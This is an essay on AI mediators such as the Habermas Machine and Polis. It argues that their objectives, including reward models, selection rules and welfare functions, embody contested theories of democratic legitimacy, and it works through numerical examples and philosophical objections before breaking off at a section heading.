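# Training objectives of AI mediators as implicit theories of legitimacy

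## What does an AI mediator do, and what is legitimacy?

An AI mediator is a system that takes in the opinions of many people and produces text meant to represent the group. The text can be a single statement, such as a paragraph on whether to lower the voting age, or a slate, which is a small set of statements. People build these systems because older ways of finding out what a group thinks have limits. Polls offer fixed answers to fixed questions. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss an issue at length, cost a lot and have room for few participants.

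Several such systems are in use or on trial. Polis, a platform launched in 2014, lets people vote on one another's short comments, and has been used in Taiwan to gather views on how to regulate Uber. The United Nations uses a similar platform, Remesh, in peacebuilding. Community Notes, on the social network X, applies related methods to fact-checking notes. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is one of the systems built on language models. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the UK.

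Each AI mediator has to select some texts over others, so it needs an objective to maximise or guarantee. The objective might be to find the statement with the most support, a statement that wins approval in every camp, or a slate of statements that represents every sizeable body of opinion. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that these choices, which seem like engineering, also carry assumptions about what makes an outcome representative. These assumptions are rarely spelled out, and the paper argues that people should be able to inspect them and judge whether they are legitimate. Assessing that argument requires some knowledge of how a mediator works and a more precise definition of "legitimate" than everyday use provides.

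### From opinions to a group statement

The systems differ a good deal in detail, but most share the same stages: opinions, candidate statements, an approval matrix, a selection rule and an output.

People first write their views in their own words. In the Habermas Machine trials, each participant had five minutes to write 10 to 200 words in private, and the average was 65. On Polis, people post short comments that everyone can see.

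The next step is to produce candidate statements, the texts that might be chosen to represent the group. On Polis and in Community Notes, participants write them, so the winning statement is always one a participant wrote, but a language model can write new ones. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the advantage with the Brexit referendum. The ballot offered the status quo or a clean break, and voters could not choose anything in between, even if an intermediate option would have drawn far more support.

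The approval matrix, which Revel and Pénigaud call the "will matrix", is a table showing who approves which statement, with a row for each person and a column for each candidate statement. The cells may hold a yes or no, a score or a rank. On Polis, people fill in the cells themselves by voting agree, disagree or pass. Hardly anybody votes on every statement, so most cells stay empty, and some systems fill the gaps by statistical inference. Remesh does so with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 percent.

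When a language model has just written the candidate statements, nobody has voted on them, so every entry in the matrix has to be predicted. The usual tool is a reward model, which takes a person's written opinion and a candidate statement and scores how much that person would like the statement. A general-purpose language model can do the same if prompted. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), the follow-up to the work of Fish and colleagues, checked two prediction methods against the real votes of 51 users. For 84 percent of the users, each method gave a higher average score to the statements the user had voted up than to those the user had voted down. This result is encouraging, but the test is lenient, since a method can rank a person's two averages correctly and still get many single cells wrong. The two methods' estimates of how sharply each user separated liked from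 disliked statements were also only weakly correlated (0.13). The paper treats this as good news, because one method was meant to serve as an independent check on the other. But the weak correlation also suggests that some of the fine detail in a predicted matrix comes from the method and not from the person.

A selection rule then turns the matrix into a choice. The Habermas Machine does this in two stages, as *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) explains. In the first stage, the language model produces 16 statements, a reward model ranks them on behalf of each group member, and a voting rule keeps only the winner. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call this a "simulated election", since no member actually votes. The system obtains four winners in this way. In the second stage, the members themselves rank those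 four, and the same voting rule picks one.

A mediator's output may be final, or it may go back to the group. In the Habermas Machine trials, participants critiqued the winning statement, and the system used their critiques to draft and select a revised one. Other mediators are not designed to produce a single text. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Polis as showing the structure of a disagreement rather than distilling it into one consensus statement, and the system of Fish and colleagues returns a slate of statements.

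### Where an objective enters

The objective can enter the system in at least four places, not just as one central formula, and the designers may ask for different things in different places. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) documents all four for the Habermas Machine's predecessor.

The text generator comes first. Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, meaning that they trained an existing language model further, using only statements that participants had rated at least 6 out of 7 for quality on average. They deliberately ignored the ratings for agreement at this point so that the generator would keep producing a range of stances. The generator therefore learned to write well, and later stages were used to please the group. Fish and colleagues instead put the objective in the generator's instructions,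 which are to write the statement that maximises the r-th highest satisfaction in a chosen set of people. In a set of 20, setting r to 20 means making the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible, while setting r to 1 means satisfying any one person as much as possible, whatever the other 19 think.

A less obvious choice is what the reward model's score should measure. Bakker and colleagues had each participant rate six statements for agreement, turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons (up to 15 per person), and trained the reward model to predict which of two statements a person with a given opinion would prefer. For Fish and colleagues, the score measures how accurately and completely a statement captures the person's own view. Someone who wants a 20 mph limit outside every school will probably agree that "road safety near schools is important" but will also feel that the sentence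 misses the point. That sentence should therefore score well with a reward model built on agreement but not with one built on representation.

The selection rule is the most visible of the four. Bakker and colleagues combined the individual scores with a function that they could set anywhere between the group's average score and the score of its least satisfied member. Because selection happened after the candidates were written, they could change this setting without retraining the generator. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report experiments that removed parts of the Habermas Machine one at a time. The simulated election, which is the selection stage, contributed most to the high endorsement of the machine's statements. But no rule can select a statement that expresses a minority's view if none of the candidates does, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas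 Machine had no special mechanism for making its candidates diverse, beyond a check against exact duplicates.

Finally, the evaluation score, which developers use to decide whether a system works, acts as an objective because they keep the versions that score well. Tessler and colleagues asked how strongly participants endorsed a statement and whether they preferred it to one written by a human mediator. Fish and colleagues matched each person to one statement on the slate and asked how well that statement represented them. A slate built to do well on Fish and colleagues' question would often score poorly if everyone rated their endorsement of every statement, because a statement that fits one group closely may put off the others.

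From here on, "objective" means whatever the mediator is built to maximise or guarantee, whether it comes from the generator, the reward model, the selection rule or the evaluation.

### One matrix, three results

A small example shows how much the selection rule alone can affect the outcome. A hundred people fall into three groups, A, B and C, and a mediator has four candidate statements, S1 to S4. Everyone in A approves S1, everyone in B approves S3 and everyone in C approves S4. Half of each group also approves S2.

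| | Group A (52 people) | Group B (34 people) | Group C (14 people) | Total approvals | Lowest approval in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 | 0% |
| S2 | 26 | 17 | 7 | 50 | 50% |
| S3 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 34 | 0% |
| S4 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 0% |
| Ranking, best to worst | S1, S2, S3, S4 | S3, S2, S4, S1 | S4, S2, S3, S1 | | |

The rankings in the bottom row are consistent with the approvals. Everyone ranks S2 second. Half of each group approves of both their first choice and S2, and the other half approves only of their first choice.

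If the rule is to choose the statement with the most approvals, S1 wins by 52 to 50, even though nobody outside group A approves of it.

Suppose instead that the rule scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any of the three groups, then chooses the statement with the highest score. This is a simple form of bridging, which means favouring statements that groups who usually disagree both approve. S2 wins with 50 percent because every other statement scores zero in two of the groups, but half of each group still does not approve of S2.

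Or suppose the mediator may publish three statements, chosen so that as many people as possible approve at least one of them. All 100 people approve at least one of S1, S3 and S4. Including S2 means dropping one of those three, which lowers the maximum to 93. So the rule leaves out S2, the only statement with support in all three groups, and someone who read the published statements would not learn that the groups had anything in common.

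Some of the three results are more sensitive to prediction errors than others. If a reward model had predicted this matrix and wrongly counted three more members of group A as approving S2, the most-approvals rule would have picked S2 by 53 to 52. It would take much larger errors to change the bridging result. For S1 to tie with S2 on lowest approval, the model would have to wrongly count half of B and half of C (24 people) as approving S1.

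None of this depends on AI. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, has many such cases, and Revel and Pénigaud give one with seven voters. Four of them rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If the option with the most first places wins, the winner is a. If each option instead earns two points for a first place and one for a second, b wins by 9 points to 8. With AI, the designers of a mediator now make this choice in software, often on behalf of people who never see the matrix.

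The matrix also omits the content of the statements. The approvals for S2 would look the same whether it is a workable compromise or a platitude that half of any group would approve.

### Rightful authority and the belief in it

All three counts are correct, so counting again cannot settle which result may represent the hundred people. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), a study of AI systems that make recommendations to groups, states that the members' preferences "alone do not determine which tradeoff should govern the final choice." Something else has to determine it. What is at stake is usually called legitimacy, the quality that gives a collective result a rightful claim to be accepted.

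The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive concept of legitimacy from a normative one. On the descriptive concept, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people living under it believe it is, whether from respect for tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality. The normative concept is a standard that power or authority must meet, regardless of what people believe. A government that claims the right to rule and is obeyed enough has authority in fact, but it may not have that right. From here on, "legitimacy" means the normative concept, and "perceived acceptance" means people's belief that something is legitimate.

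Much of the evidence about AI mediators bears on perceived acceptance at best. If 90 percent of participants say they agree with a group statement, they have said that they like its content, but not that it has any right to speak for them. Even if they had said so, they could be wrong. These two attitudes often differ in ordinary elections, where a voter may detest the winner but have no doubt that the winner won.

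An experiment by Bakker and colleagues illustrates the gap. They sometimes generated a group's statement from only some of its members' opinions, without telling anyone. The members whose opinions they left out were more likely to dissent, so approval ratings do detect some kinds of unfair treatment. But the members whose opinions were included had no way of noticing the omission, and their approval was sincere. Outside an experiment, most people would probably say that secretly discarding a member's opinion makes a group statement defective, and that no amount of approval from the others can repair it.

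Not everyone accepts such a clean division. The political theorist David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of those subject to it, which is different from their believing it to be legitimate. On a view like this, it would be worth asking participants what they consider a fair way to choose a statement, because how much they like the chosen statement is little evidence of that.

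Legitimacy is also a weaker standard than justice or correctness. John Rawls thought that institutions could be legitimate and still unjust. That weakness makes legitimacy useful to a divided group, whose members need a way to accept a result while still disagreeing about its merits.

### Procedure and outcome

Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy comes from procedure or outcome, and this is one of the main divisions in the debate. According to pure proceduralism, a democratic decision is legitimate if it was made in the right way, regardless of its quality. Proceduralists argue that because people disagree and have no shared standard for judging results, a fair procedure is the only thing they can all be asked to respect.

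David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is fair too. If a mediator drew one of the hundred people above at random and published that person's favourite statement, everybody would have the same chance, so the method would treat them all equally. But it could never publish S2, which everybody ranks second, and few people would accept the result as the voice of the group. Proceduralists reply that democracy is fair in a way that a lottery is not. Thomas Christiano, for instance, argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. The reply has some force, but it means that "fair procedure" must be defined in much more detail before anyone can use it to build a mediator.

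Instrumentalists hold instead that a procedure is only as good as its results. Their best-known argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem. The standard version assumes that one of two options is correct, that voters judge independently, and that each is more likely than not to pick the correct option. A majority is then even more likely to pick it, and its chances improve as the number of voters grows. The theorem needs a correct answer, and it is far from obvious that "what does this group think?" has one. Revel and Pénigaud argue that it doesn't, because no collective will exists apart from the procedures people use to represent it. Their argument may leave room for a more modest standard, that the text should be true to what people said. By that standard, "a narrow majority supports S1" is accurate, while "the group supports S1" misrepresents 48 people out of 100.

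Many philosophers combine the two. Jürgen Habermas, after whom the Habermas Machine is named, holds that decisions get their legitimacy from public deliberation, which can confer it only because citizens expect the results to be of reasonable quality.

The distinction helps separate objections to AI mediators that are easily confused, some of which have nothing to do with the text. Revel and Pénigaud point out that voters in an election decide how their own preferences count and can see the rule that adds them up, while hardly anyone can interpret how a system infers preferences from prose. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine confines people to writing and rating opinions in private. If legitimacy comes from citizens giving reasons to one another in public, that defect remains even when everyone likes the statement. The Habermas Machine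 partly addresses Revel and Pénigaud's objection by having participants rank the last four statements themselves, but it does not address Palomo Hernández's, because participants in its trials never spoke to each other.

Legitimacy is relevant to AI mediators because a statement sent to a ministry as the view of the public is presented on behalf of people who may reject it. Most theories of legitimacy concern states, which can force people to obey, whereas a group statement forces nobody to do anything. How much legitimacy a statement needs seems to depend on its use. Revel and Pénigaud would let AI-made collective judgements guide public debate but not bind anyone. Computer scientists now use the word themselves. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which studies how a society might agree on which options are acceptable at all, assumes that legitimacy rests on how well the result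 represents and respects the input of those it affects. Bakker and colleagues went further in 2022. They wrote that other language models take their "source of legitimacy" from outside references that people generally agree to be truthful and unbiased, whereas their own was optimised to produce statements that a specific group would agree with. Their description of a training method thus gives agreement the role that a theory of legitimacy would otherwise fill.

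## How can an objective contain a view of legitimacy?

Bakker and colleagues were training a language model, not writing political philosophy. They needed something for the model to maximise, and they chose predicted agreement. To say that such a choice contains a view of legitimacy can sound like accusing engineers of a hidden agenda. But the argument concerns what would have to be true for the output to deserve acceptance as the group's view, whatever the engineers had in mind. It goes in steps:

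1. To get from many opinions to one output, somebody has to settle whose agreement counts, how to measure it, how to combine it, and what form of result speaks for the group.
2. Different answers can produce different outputs from the same people with the same opinions.
3. The participants' opinions about the topic cannot supply the answers, because they do not add up to a collective result until somebody has settled all four matters.
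4. Reasonable theories of democracy give conflicting answers.
5. An output has a rightful claim to stand for the group only if the answers behind it are defensible.
6. Therefore, anyone who presents a mediator's output as the view of the group relies on a contested view of legitimacy.

An objective can contain a view of legitimacy in the fairly weak sense that defending the objective requires that view, even if its designers never considered it. Similarly, a landlord who splits a building's water bill equally between four flats may never have thought about fairness. But if the tenant who lives alone complains about paying as much as the family of five upstairs, the landlord can defend the split only by explaining why the bill should be divided by flat rather than by person.

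### Four matters to settle

Much of the support for the first three steps comes from a paper on a different subject, *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020). Baum discusses proposals to make AI systems behave well by having them learn society's ethical views and act on the combination, so that programmers need not impose their own. He objects that society has no single combined view for a machine to learn. Designers have to decide on standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to merge them), and each decision can change the combined view.

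The same decisions arise if a town council uses a mediator to find out what the town thinks of a 20 mph limit outside a school. Residents presumably have standing. It is less clear whether commuters from the next town or the school's pupils do. The pupils are too young to vote but have the most to lose from a speeding car. Baum points out that about a quarter of humanity is under 15. A process that leaves out children therefore ignores many people, and its results may be skewed wherever the generations disagree.

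Measuring people's views is difficult because they do not hold one consistent set. Baum imagines an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A system that observes her driving will infer that she favours speed, while one that relies on a questionnaire will infer the opposite, and either result could reasonably be called her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount future gains and losses compared with present ones. The estimated rates ran from minus 6 percent, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means not valuing the future at all. Some of the spread comes from asking about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the methods.

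Suppose a rule must aggregate three councillors' rankings of three policies. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever policy the rule selects, a majority prefers a different one. Designers could try to break the deadlock by asking how strongly each person feels, but then they need a scale for comparing one person's feelings with another's. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything else. If one resident thinks nobody may endanger a child for a quicker journey, and another thinks no council may tell people how to drive, adding up the strengths of their views gives no answer, and capping those strengths misrepresents both residents.

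Baum stops at three decisions because an AI system that has to act needs a single view to act on. A mediator only has to produce text, so the form of the result is a fourth decision. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists several forms of agreement, including consensus, compromise and acquiescence to difference, and acknowledges that deliberation may instead end in disagreement. It also discusses whether participants recognise such outcomes as legitimate. A comparison based largely on Revel and Pénigaud shows that existing tools differ on Baum's three decisions and on the form of the result.

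| | Standing | Measurement | Aggregation | Form of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A random sample | Answers to fixed questions | Counting | Percentages |
| Polis | Whoever joins | Votes on comments | Looking for support across clusters of opinion | Comments, with a map of the clusters |
| Habermas Machine | Members of a small group | Predicted rankings, then real ones | A ranked voting rule | One statement |
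| Generative Social Choice | Survey participants | Predicted ratings | Choosing statements that cover sizeable groups | A slate |

These answers must come from outside the process, at least at the start. A democracy can vote on who gets to vote, but the voters in the first such vote must be determined some other way. Baum notes that American women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. He concludes that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because their decisions determine how the AI would figure it out.

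Baum acknowledges that the choice of aggregation method makes no difference when measurement shows that everybody holds the same view. But designers have to choose a method before they know whether the group will agree, and people who already agree rarely call in a mediator.

### What theories of democracy would recommend

Designers can't just follow the correct theory of democracy, because people don't agree on which one it is. If democracy is a fair way of adding up preferences, the council should count how many people favor each option. Deliberative theories put more weight on the reasons people give one another, but deliberative theorists disagree about what good deliberation should produce.

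*Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes part of that disagreement. Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral outlooks can each accept the same political principles. A rough local equivalent would be a statement that some residents accept because it protects children and others because it makes their street quieter. The political theorists Niemeyer and Dryzek responded to criticism of consensus by proposing "meta-consensus", in which people need not agree on what to do, provided that they agree on which values are legitimate, which beliefs are credible and which options are open to consideration. On that view, the council should perhaps publish a short list of acceptable speed policies, with the considerations that bear on each, rather than a statement of "what the town thinks". Other theorists, including Chantal Mouffe, regard conflict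 as a permanent part of politics and might prefer a record of who opposes whom and why.

The argument holds as long as two of these theories are defensible and conflict, even if the theories are not all equally good. A majoritarian can still reply that the other theories are mistaken and that majority rule is the only legitimate method. The majoritarian may be right, but the council would have to defend that claim as a position in political philosophy.

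### Is there a collective will to measure?

Revel and Pénigaud think it is a mistake to assume that a group has a will in the way a room has a temperature, and that the best objective is the one that measures it most accurately. They trace this mistake to tools much older than language models. Designers who make it might hope that aiming for accuracy lets them avoid taking a view of legitimacy.

An opinion poll relies on what Revel and Pénigaud call the microcosm hypothesis, that the opinions of a small, representative sample can stand for those of the whole population. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced, inform the sample and let its members discuss the issue before asking them again. The results show what the public would think if everyone had a better opportunity to consider the issue, which may be quite different from what the public does think.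 Polis and Community Notes rely on a bridging hypothesis, that a statement is representative if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it. Any tool that uses an approval matrix also assumes that a table of scores can capture political opinion. Revel and Pénigaud doubt this because the table leaves out the reasons and experiences behind each score.

The tools could not work without a meaning for "representative", and each of these hypotheses gives it one, so none of them is a blunder. Revel and Pénigaud object that people cannot consent to hypotheses that nobody has stated to them.

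This rests on their claim that the collective will is indeterminate. Their seven-voter example illustrates the conflict between rules, and they point out that preferences also depend on how people are asked for them. A secret ballot, which protects voters from pressure, can give a different result from a public vote, which makes them answerable to their neighbours. It is not obvious which result reflects what the people really want. Theorists also disagree about what a general will would be. Rousseau, who made the term famous, used it both for the outcome of a majority vote under certain conditions and for the decision that each person would reach after due reflection.

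The conflict between rules shows that the will of a divided group is indeterminate, but it doesn't show this for a united group. If 95 people out of 100 approve a statement and no other statement comes close, most rules for choosing a single statement will choose that one. The effect of how people are asked is more troubling, because even a near-unanimous vote might have gone differently if people had been asked in another way.

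Revel and Pénigaud hold that some outputs are better than others, and they call the good ones "reasonable representations". Such a representation responds to real changes in people's opinions, so it is not arbitrary, but it is still an interpretation and can be wrong. They compare it to a compass, which helps a group find its bearings without prescribing a route, rather than to a geodetic marker, one of the fixed points from which surveyors measure. They are also cautious because a government that could claim a text perfectly embodied what the people want could silence its opponents in the name of a will that they supposedly share.

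The argument also applies to Revel and Pénigaud's own proposal. Their "AI Reflectors" would prompt people to think through their views, then have a language model summarise where they agree and disagree, possibly without an approval matrix. But a model that writes the summary directly still gives some opinions more room than others, and nobody can inspect the rule by which it does so. Revel and Pénigaud accept that dropping the matrix makes the output harder to interpret, and they propose testing whether such summaries favour the majority or represent opinions in proportion.

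### Agreement as a goal

Palomo Hernández looks for the norms in a single system, the Habermas Machine, using what its developers have published. Some of these norms concern the trials more than the machine. A language model generated the debate questions from examples the developers had written, and the developers then removed questions that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments. One of the examples asked whether it would be a good idea to "further increase taxes for corporations", and the word "further" suggests that taxes have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández objects that in a democracy the community should set its own agenda. That is a fair complaint about the trials, but he grants that a group could use the machine on its own questions.

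Palomo Hernández's deeper objection is that the machine is built on the premise that agreement is possible, desirable and necessary, since a process that ended without an agreed statement would count as a failure. In his account, Habermas did not hold this view. Habermas thought people who deliberate have to be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their positions on one another, but he also thought deliberation could succeed without reaching it. In a 2022 article he even described consensus as "unattainable". Any result, and the rules that produced it, must also stay open to challenge. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* also draws on Habermas to question a machine that generates consensus, and Reber's *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse* calls the Habermas Machine "misnamed".

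The developers, Tessler and colleagues, gave a partial answer in 2026 when they wrote that common ground can be a statement that the group agrees on one thing but disagrees on another, which could then set the agenda for further discussion. If so, the machine need not manufacture a consensus. But it still has to return a statement, and its developers judge it largely by how strongly people endorse that statement. Someone who thinks that no single text should represent the group can say so in a critique, but the critique will only help produce another text. Palomo Hernández seems right that the design makes some kind of agreement necessary, even if only about where people disagree.

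Palomo Hernández also describes the machine's idea of fairness as utilitarian, meaning that it aims for the greatest total satisfaction. This description fits the machine's 2022 predecessor better. One setting of that system, built by Bakker and colleagues, chose the statement with the highest average score, which is utilitarian in form. The 2024 system uses a ranked voting rule instead. Rankings record which statements someone prefers but not by how much, so the system has no amounts of satisfaction to add up.

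Part of the criticism still holds. Both systems start from people's preferences, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what their preferences should be. Participants in the 2024 trials did shift their positions, and groups ended up less divided, but Palomo Hernández would answer that they were responding to a machine's text rather than to reasons other participants gave them.

The switch to rankings is good evidence for the larger argument. Tessler and colleagues note that averaging scores is computationally simpler, but it assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed directly against another's, which they call questionable. Averaging may also reward people who exaggerate. That concern is partly practical, but whether strength of preference can be compared between people is an old dispute in ethics and economics, and the developers could not choose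 a formula without acting as if one side were right.

### Objections and replies

An engineer may choose a rule for combining people's views without meaning to assert a theory, for example by averaging scores because the code is short. Baum finds that designers who prefer to leave ethics to society cannot, because they still have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and it was soon repeating obscenities because a vocal minority talked to it the most. Baum sees no sign that Microsoft meant Tay to learn its ethics this way, but in effect Tay had a rule that gave the most weight to whoever talked most. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on aligning AI with human values tends to rely on combining many people's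 views, often only implicitly.

The objection does show that "implicit theory" can be too grand a phrase. Averaging suits both a utilitarian and someone who believes that there is a correct answer and that pooling many judgements will get close to it. We can't infer a complete theory from a formula, but we can tell which theories it is incompatible with. For example, averaging is incompatible with the view that one member's grave objection should be enough to block a statement.

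A formula proposed by Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, brings the commitments into the open. It scores each candidate statement as

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects the clusters of opinion, diversity measures how well it reflects the minority clusters, and erasure measures how far it leaves out important criticisms. The four weights add up to 1. Suppose statement P scores 0.8 for endorsement, 0.5 for coverage, 0.3 for diversity and 0.6 for erasure, while statement Q scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. If endorsement has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, P scores higher overall, by 0.58 to 0.54. With equal weights, Q scores higher, by 0.45 to 0.25. Zaghouani says that the weights "encode normative assumptions" and wants participants' representatives to help set limits on them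 in advance. An engineer who leaves erasure out of the formula has set its weight to zero, and has in effect decided that omitting a criticism should not lower a statement's score.

A more serious objection is that the output is only a draft. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's statements as proposals, which participants can criticise, revise, approve or reject. If people are free to reject a statement, it may not matter much how the machine produced it. Revel and Pénigaud accept much of this. They hold that an AI-made judgement gets its democratic legitimacy from people's free judgements about it, and that people must be able to recognise it as their own.

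But a right to reject covers only what people get to see. Before the members of a Habermas Machine group rank anything, the system has already discarded most of its candidate statements based on predicted preferences, so the members cannot object to losing a statement they never saw. The right also belongs only to participants. Tessler and colleagues recognise that the results could affect far more people than took part, and a commuter who reads in the newspaper that the town wants a 20 mph limit has had no chance to reject the draft.

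Better procedures would help, but they too require decisions about standing. Zaghouani would have people ratify the final text, with a right of veto, and would let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Each participant would get three challenges per round, and those from under-represented clusters would get more. Under the proposed formula, someone whose cluster makes up a tenth of the representation would get 4.8. This may well be fair, but somebody has to justify giving some members of the group more power than others.

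The remaining objection is that if a mediator helps a divided group move forward quickly and cheaply, perhaps nobody needs to ask whether it is legitimate. Baum answers a similar argument, that combining many people's views gives better results, by asking what "better" means. The standard cannot come from the combined views themselves, since that would be circular, so it has to come from an ethical view that somebody already holds. Speed, for example, benefits a council that wants to close a dispute but harms residents who think the dispute has hardly begun. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, by Oleart and Palomo Hernández, adds that treating the difficulties of deliberation as problems for technology to fix takes the politics out of them.

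Tessler and colleagues give an example of a useful objective that turned out to be contested. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys took account of the time patients had spent waiting and the years of life they could expect to gain. People objected that the system might discriminate against the elderly and overlook medical urgency, even though both criteria sound sensible and practical. The process of replacing it took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, and produced an algorithm that weighed ten variables.

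Usefulness is enough when everyone involved shares the purpose. If a facilitator wants a rough text to start a conversation and the group is happy with that, they need no theory of democracy. An instrumentalist may hold that good results are what make a decision legitimate. That position is respectable, but it is itself a theory of legitimacy, so it does not show that designers can do without one.

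### From advice to binding decisions

These replies are stronger in some settings than in others, because how much justification an output needs depends on how people use it. If the council's facilitator reads the mediator's text to prepare for a meeting, the text only has to be helpful. If the council publishes it as a summary of what participants said, it has to be accurate, and readers need to know how the mediator chose it. Reber thinks such tools resemble sophisticated surveys more than genuine deliberation, and the standards of a good survey may be enough for a published summary.

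If the council calls the text "the view of the town", it has much more to justify. It has to explain why the people it consulted can speak for everyone else, and why a single statement is the right way to report the views of a divided town. If it then uses that statement to set the speed limit, it also owes drivers who never took part a reason to obey, a way to challenge the decision and an official who will answer for it.

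Revel and Pénigaud would stop before that last stage. They rely on Habermas's distinction between two tracks of democratic politics. On the informal track, in cafés, associations and online forums, people discover problems and try out reasons without having to decide anything. Parliaments, courts and other institutions then turn public opinion into binding decisions, which they have to justify. Revel and Pénigaud place AI-made judgements on the informal track, where these can put pressure on institutions but cannot replace them. They complain that hardly anyone can see how a system infers preferences, and add that a language model cannot answer for its choices as an official can. They also fear that people would stop questioning a system they believed to be wiser than themselves.

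The complaint about visibility is much weaker if a mediator counts real votes by a published rule, and many voters could not explain the rules of their existing elections either. Responsibility is a harder problem for AI, but a council could take responsibility for adopting a statement, as it does when it follows a consultant's report. Giving a mediator a formal role may therefore be defensible, provided that identifiable people make the decision and can be held accountable for it.

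The label "advisory" is less reassuring when a council adopts every statement its mediator produces without debate or amendment. The council has then let the mediator decide, and it owes residents the justification that a binding decision requires.

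## What does maximising endorsement assume?

An endorsement objective selects the statement with the most support. "Most support" can mean that people agree with the statement most strongly on average, or that more people prefer it to its rivals, and these two measures can select different statements. Google DeepMind researchers have built a mediator on each. In 2022 Bakker and colleagues maximised average agreement, and in 2024 Tessler and colleagues used a ranked vote in the Habermas Machine.

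### From the average to the worst-off member

To turn the members' predicted scores into one score for the group, the 2022 system uses a social welfare function, a type of formula from economics. Bakker and colleagues used a whole family of them:

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the scores of the n members, and α (alpha) sets how heavily the formula penalises inequality between them. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, the utilitarian setting. Raising α gives low scores more influence. As α approaches infinity, W approaches the score of the least satisfied member, and Bakker and colleagues call this limit Rawlsian. When α is 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores.

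Suppose four people rate two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| | Scores | Average (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Minimum (α → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive statement | 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Compromise | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The divisive statement has the higher average, while the compromise has the higher geometric mean and minimum. The ranking reverses at an α of just under 0.5, and the four people's opinions don't determine which side of that value α should be on.

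Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of formula affected real groups. They had the system select statements by average, geometric mean or minimum, asked participants to rate them, and scored the ratings by all three formulas. If the choice mattered, the statements selected by each formula should have scored best on that formula, but none showed this advantage. The only clear difference was in the opposite direction, because the least satisfied members were happier with statements selected for the average than with those selected for the minimum.

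Their explanation is that maximising the average already helped dissenters. In 41 percent of rounds on questions that divided a group, the average-maximising system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The same generator without the selection step did so in 32 percent.

In one of Bakker and colleagues' examples, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and only one wanted a ban. The average-maximising system wrote that the home is a private space and that there should be no ban, which the four rated 5, 7, 3 and 7. Without the selection step, the generator proposed a ban where children are present, which they rated 4, 6, 2 and 4. All four, including the person who wanted the ban, rated the first statement higher, so it would have been chosen over the second whatever the value of α. The functions favour different statements only when helping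 one member means disappointing another, and the 16 candidates that the system chose from may not often have involved that trade-off. Bakker and colleagues conclude only that their results do not show that the functions lead to different behaviour.

### Why the average?

The utilitarian case is that everybody's satisfaction should count equally, and that a strong feeling should count for more than a weak one. The economist John Harsanyi supported it with a thought experiment. In this example, you would choose between the two statements without knowing which of the four people you will turn out to be. The divisive statement gives you a three in four chance of a 7 and a one in four chance of a 1, which averages 5.5. The compromise gives you a certain 5. Someone who goes by expected satisfaction will always choose the option with the higher average, which here is the divisive statement.

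Rawls used a similar thought experiment to reach a different conclusion. He held that people who did not know their place in society would guard against ending up in the worst position. But he was writing about a society's basic institutions, which shape people's whole lives, and a person who dislikes a group statement loses much less. The minimum rule also gives one member a great deal of power. Under this rule, a statement that everybody rates 3 beats one that three people rate 7 and one rates 2, a result few groups would welcome.

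Still, Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats one person's losses as if another's gains could cancel them, and his objection applies to group statements too. Nobody in the example gave the average rating of 5.5. Three people are delighted with the statement, and the fourth person's name is now under a text they strongly reject.

### Comparing one person's agreement with another's

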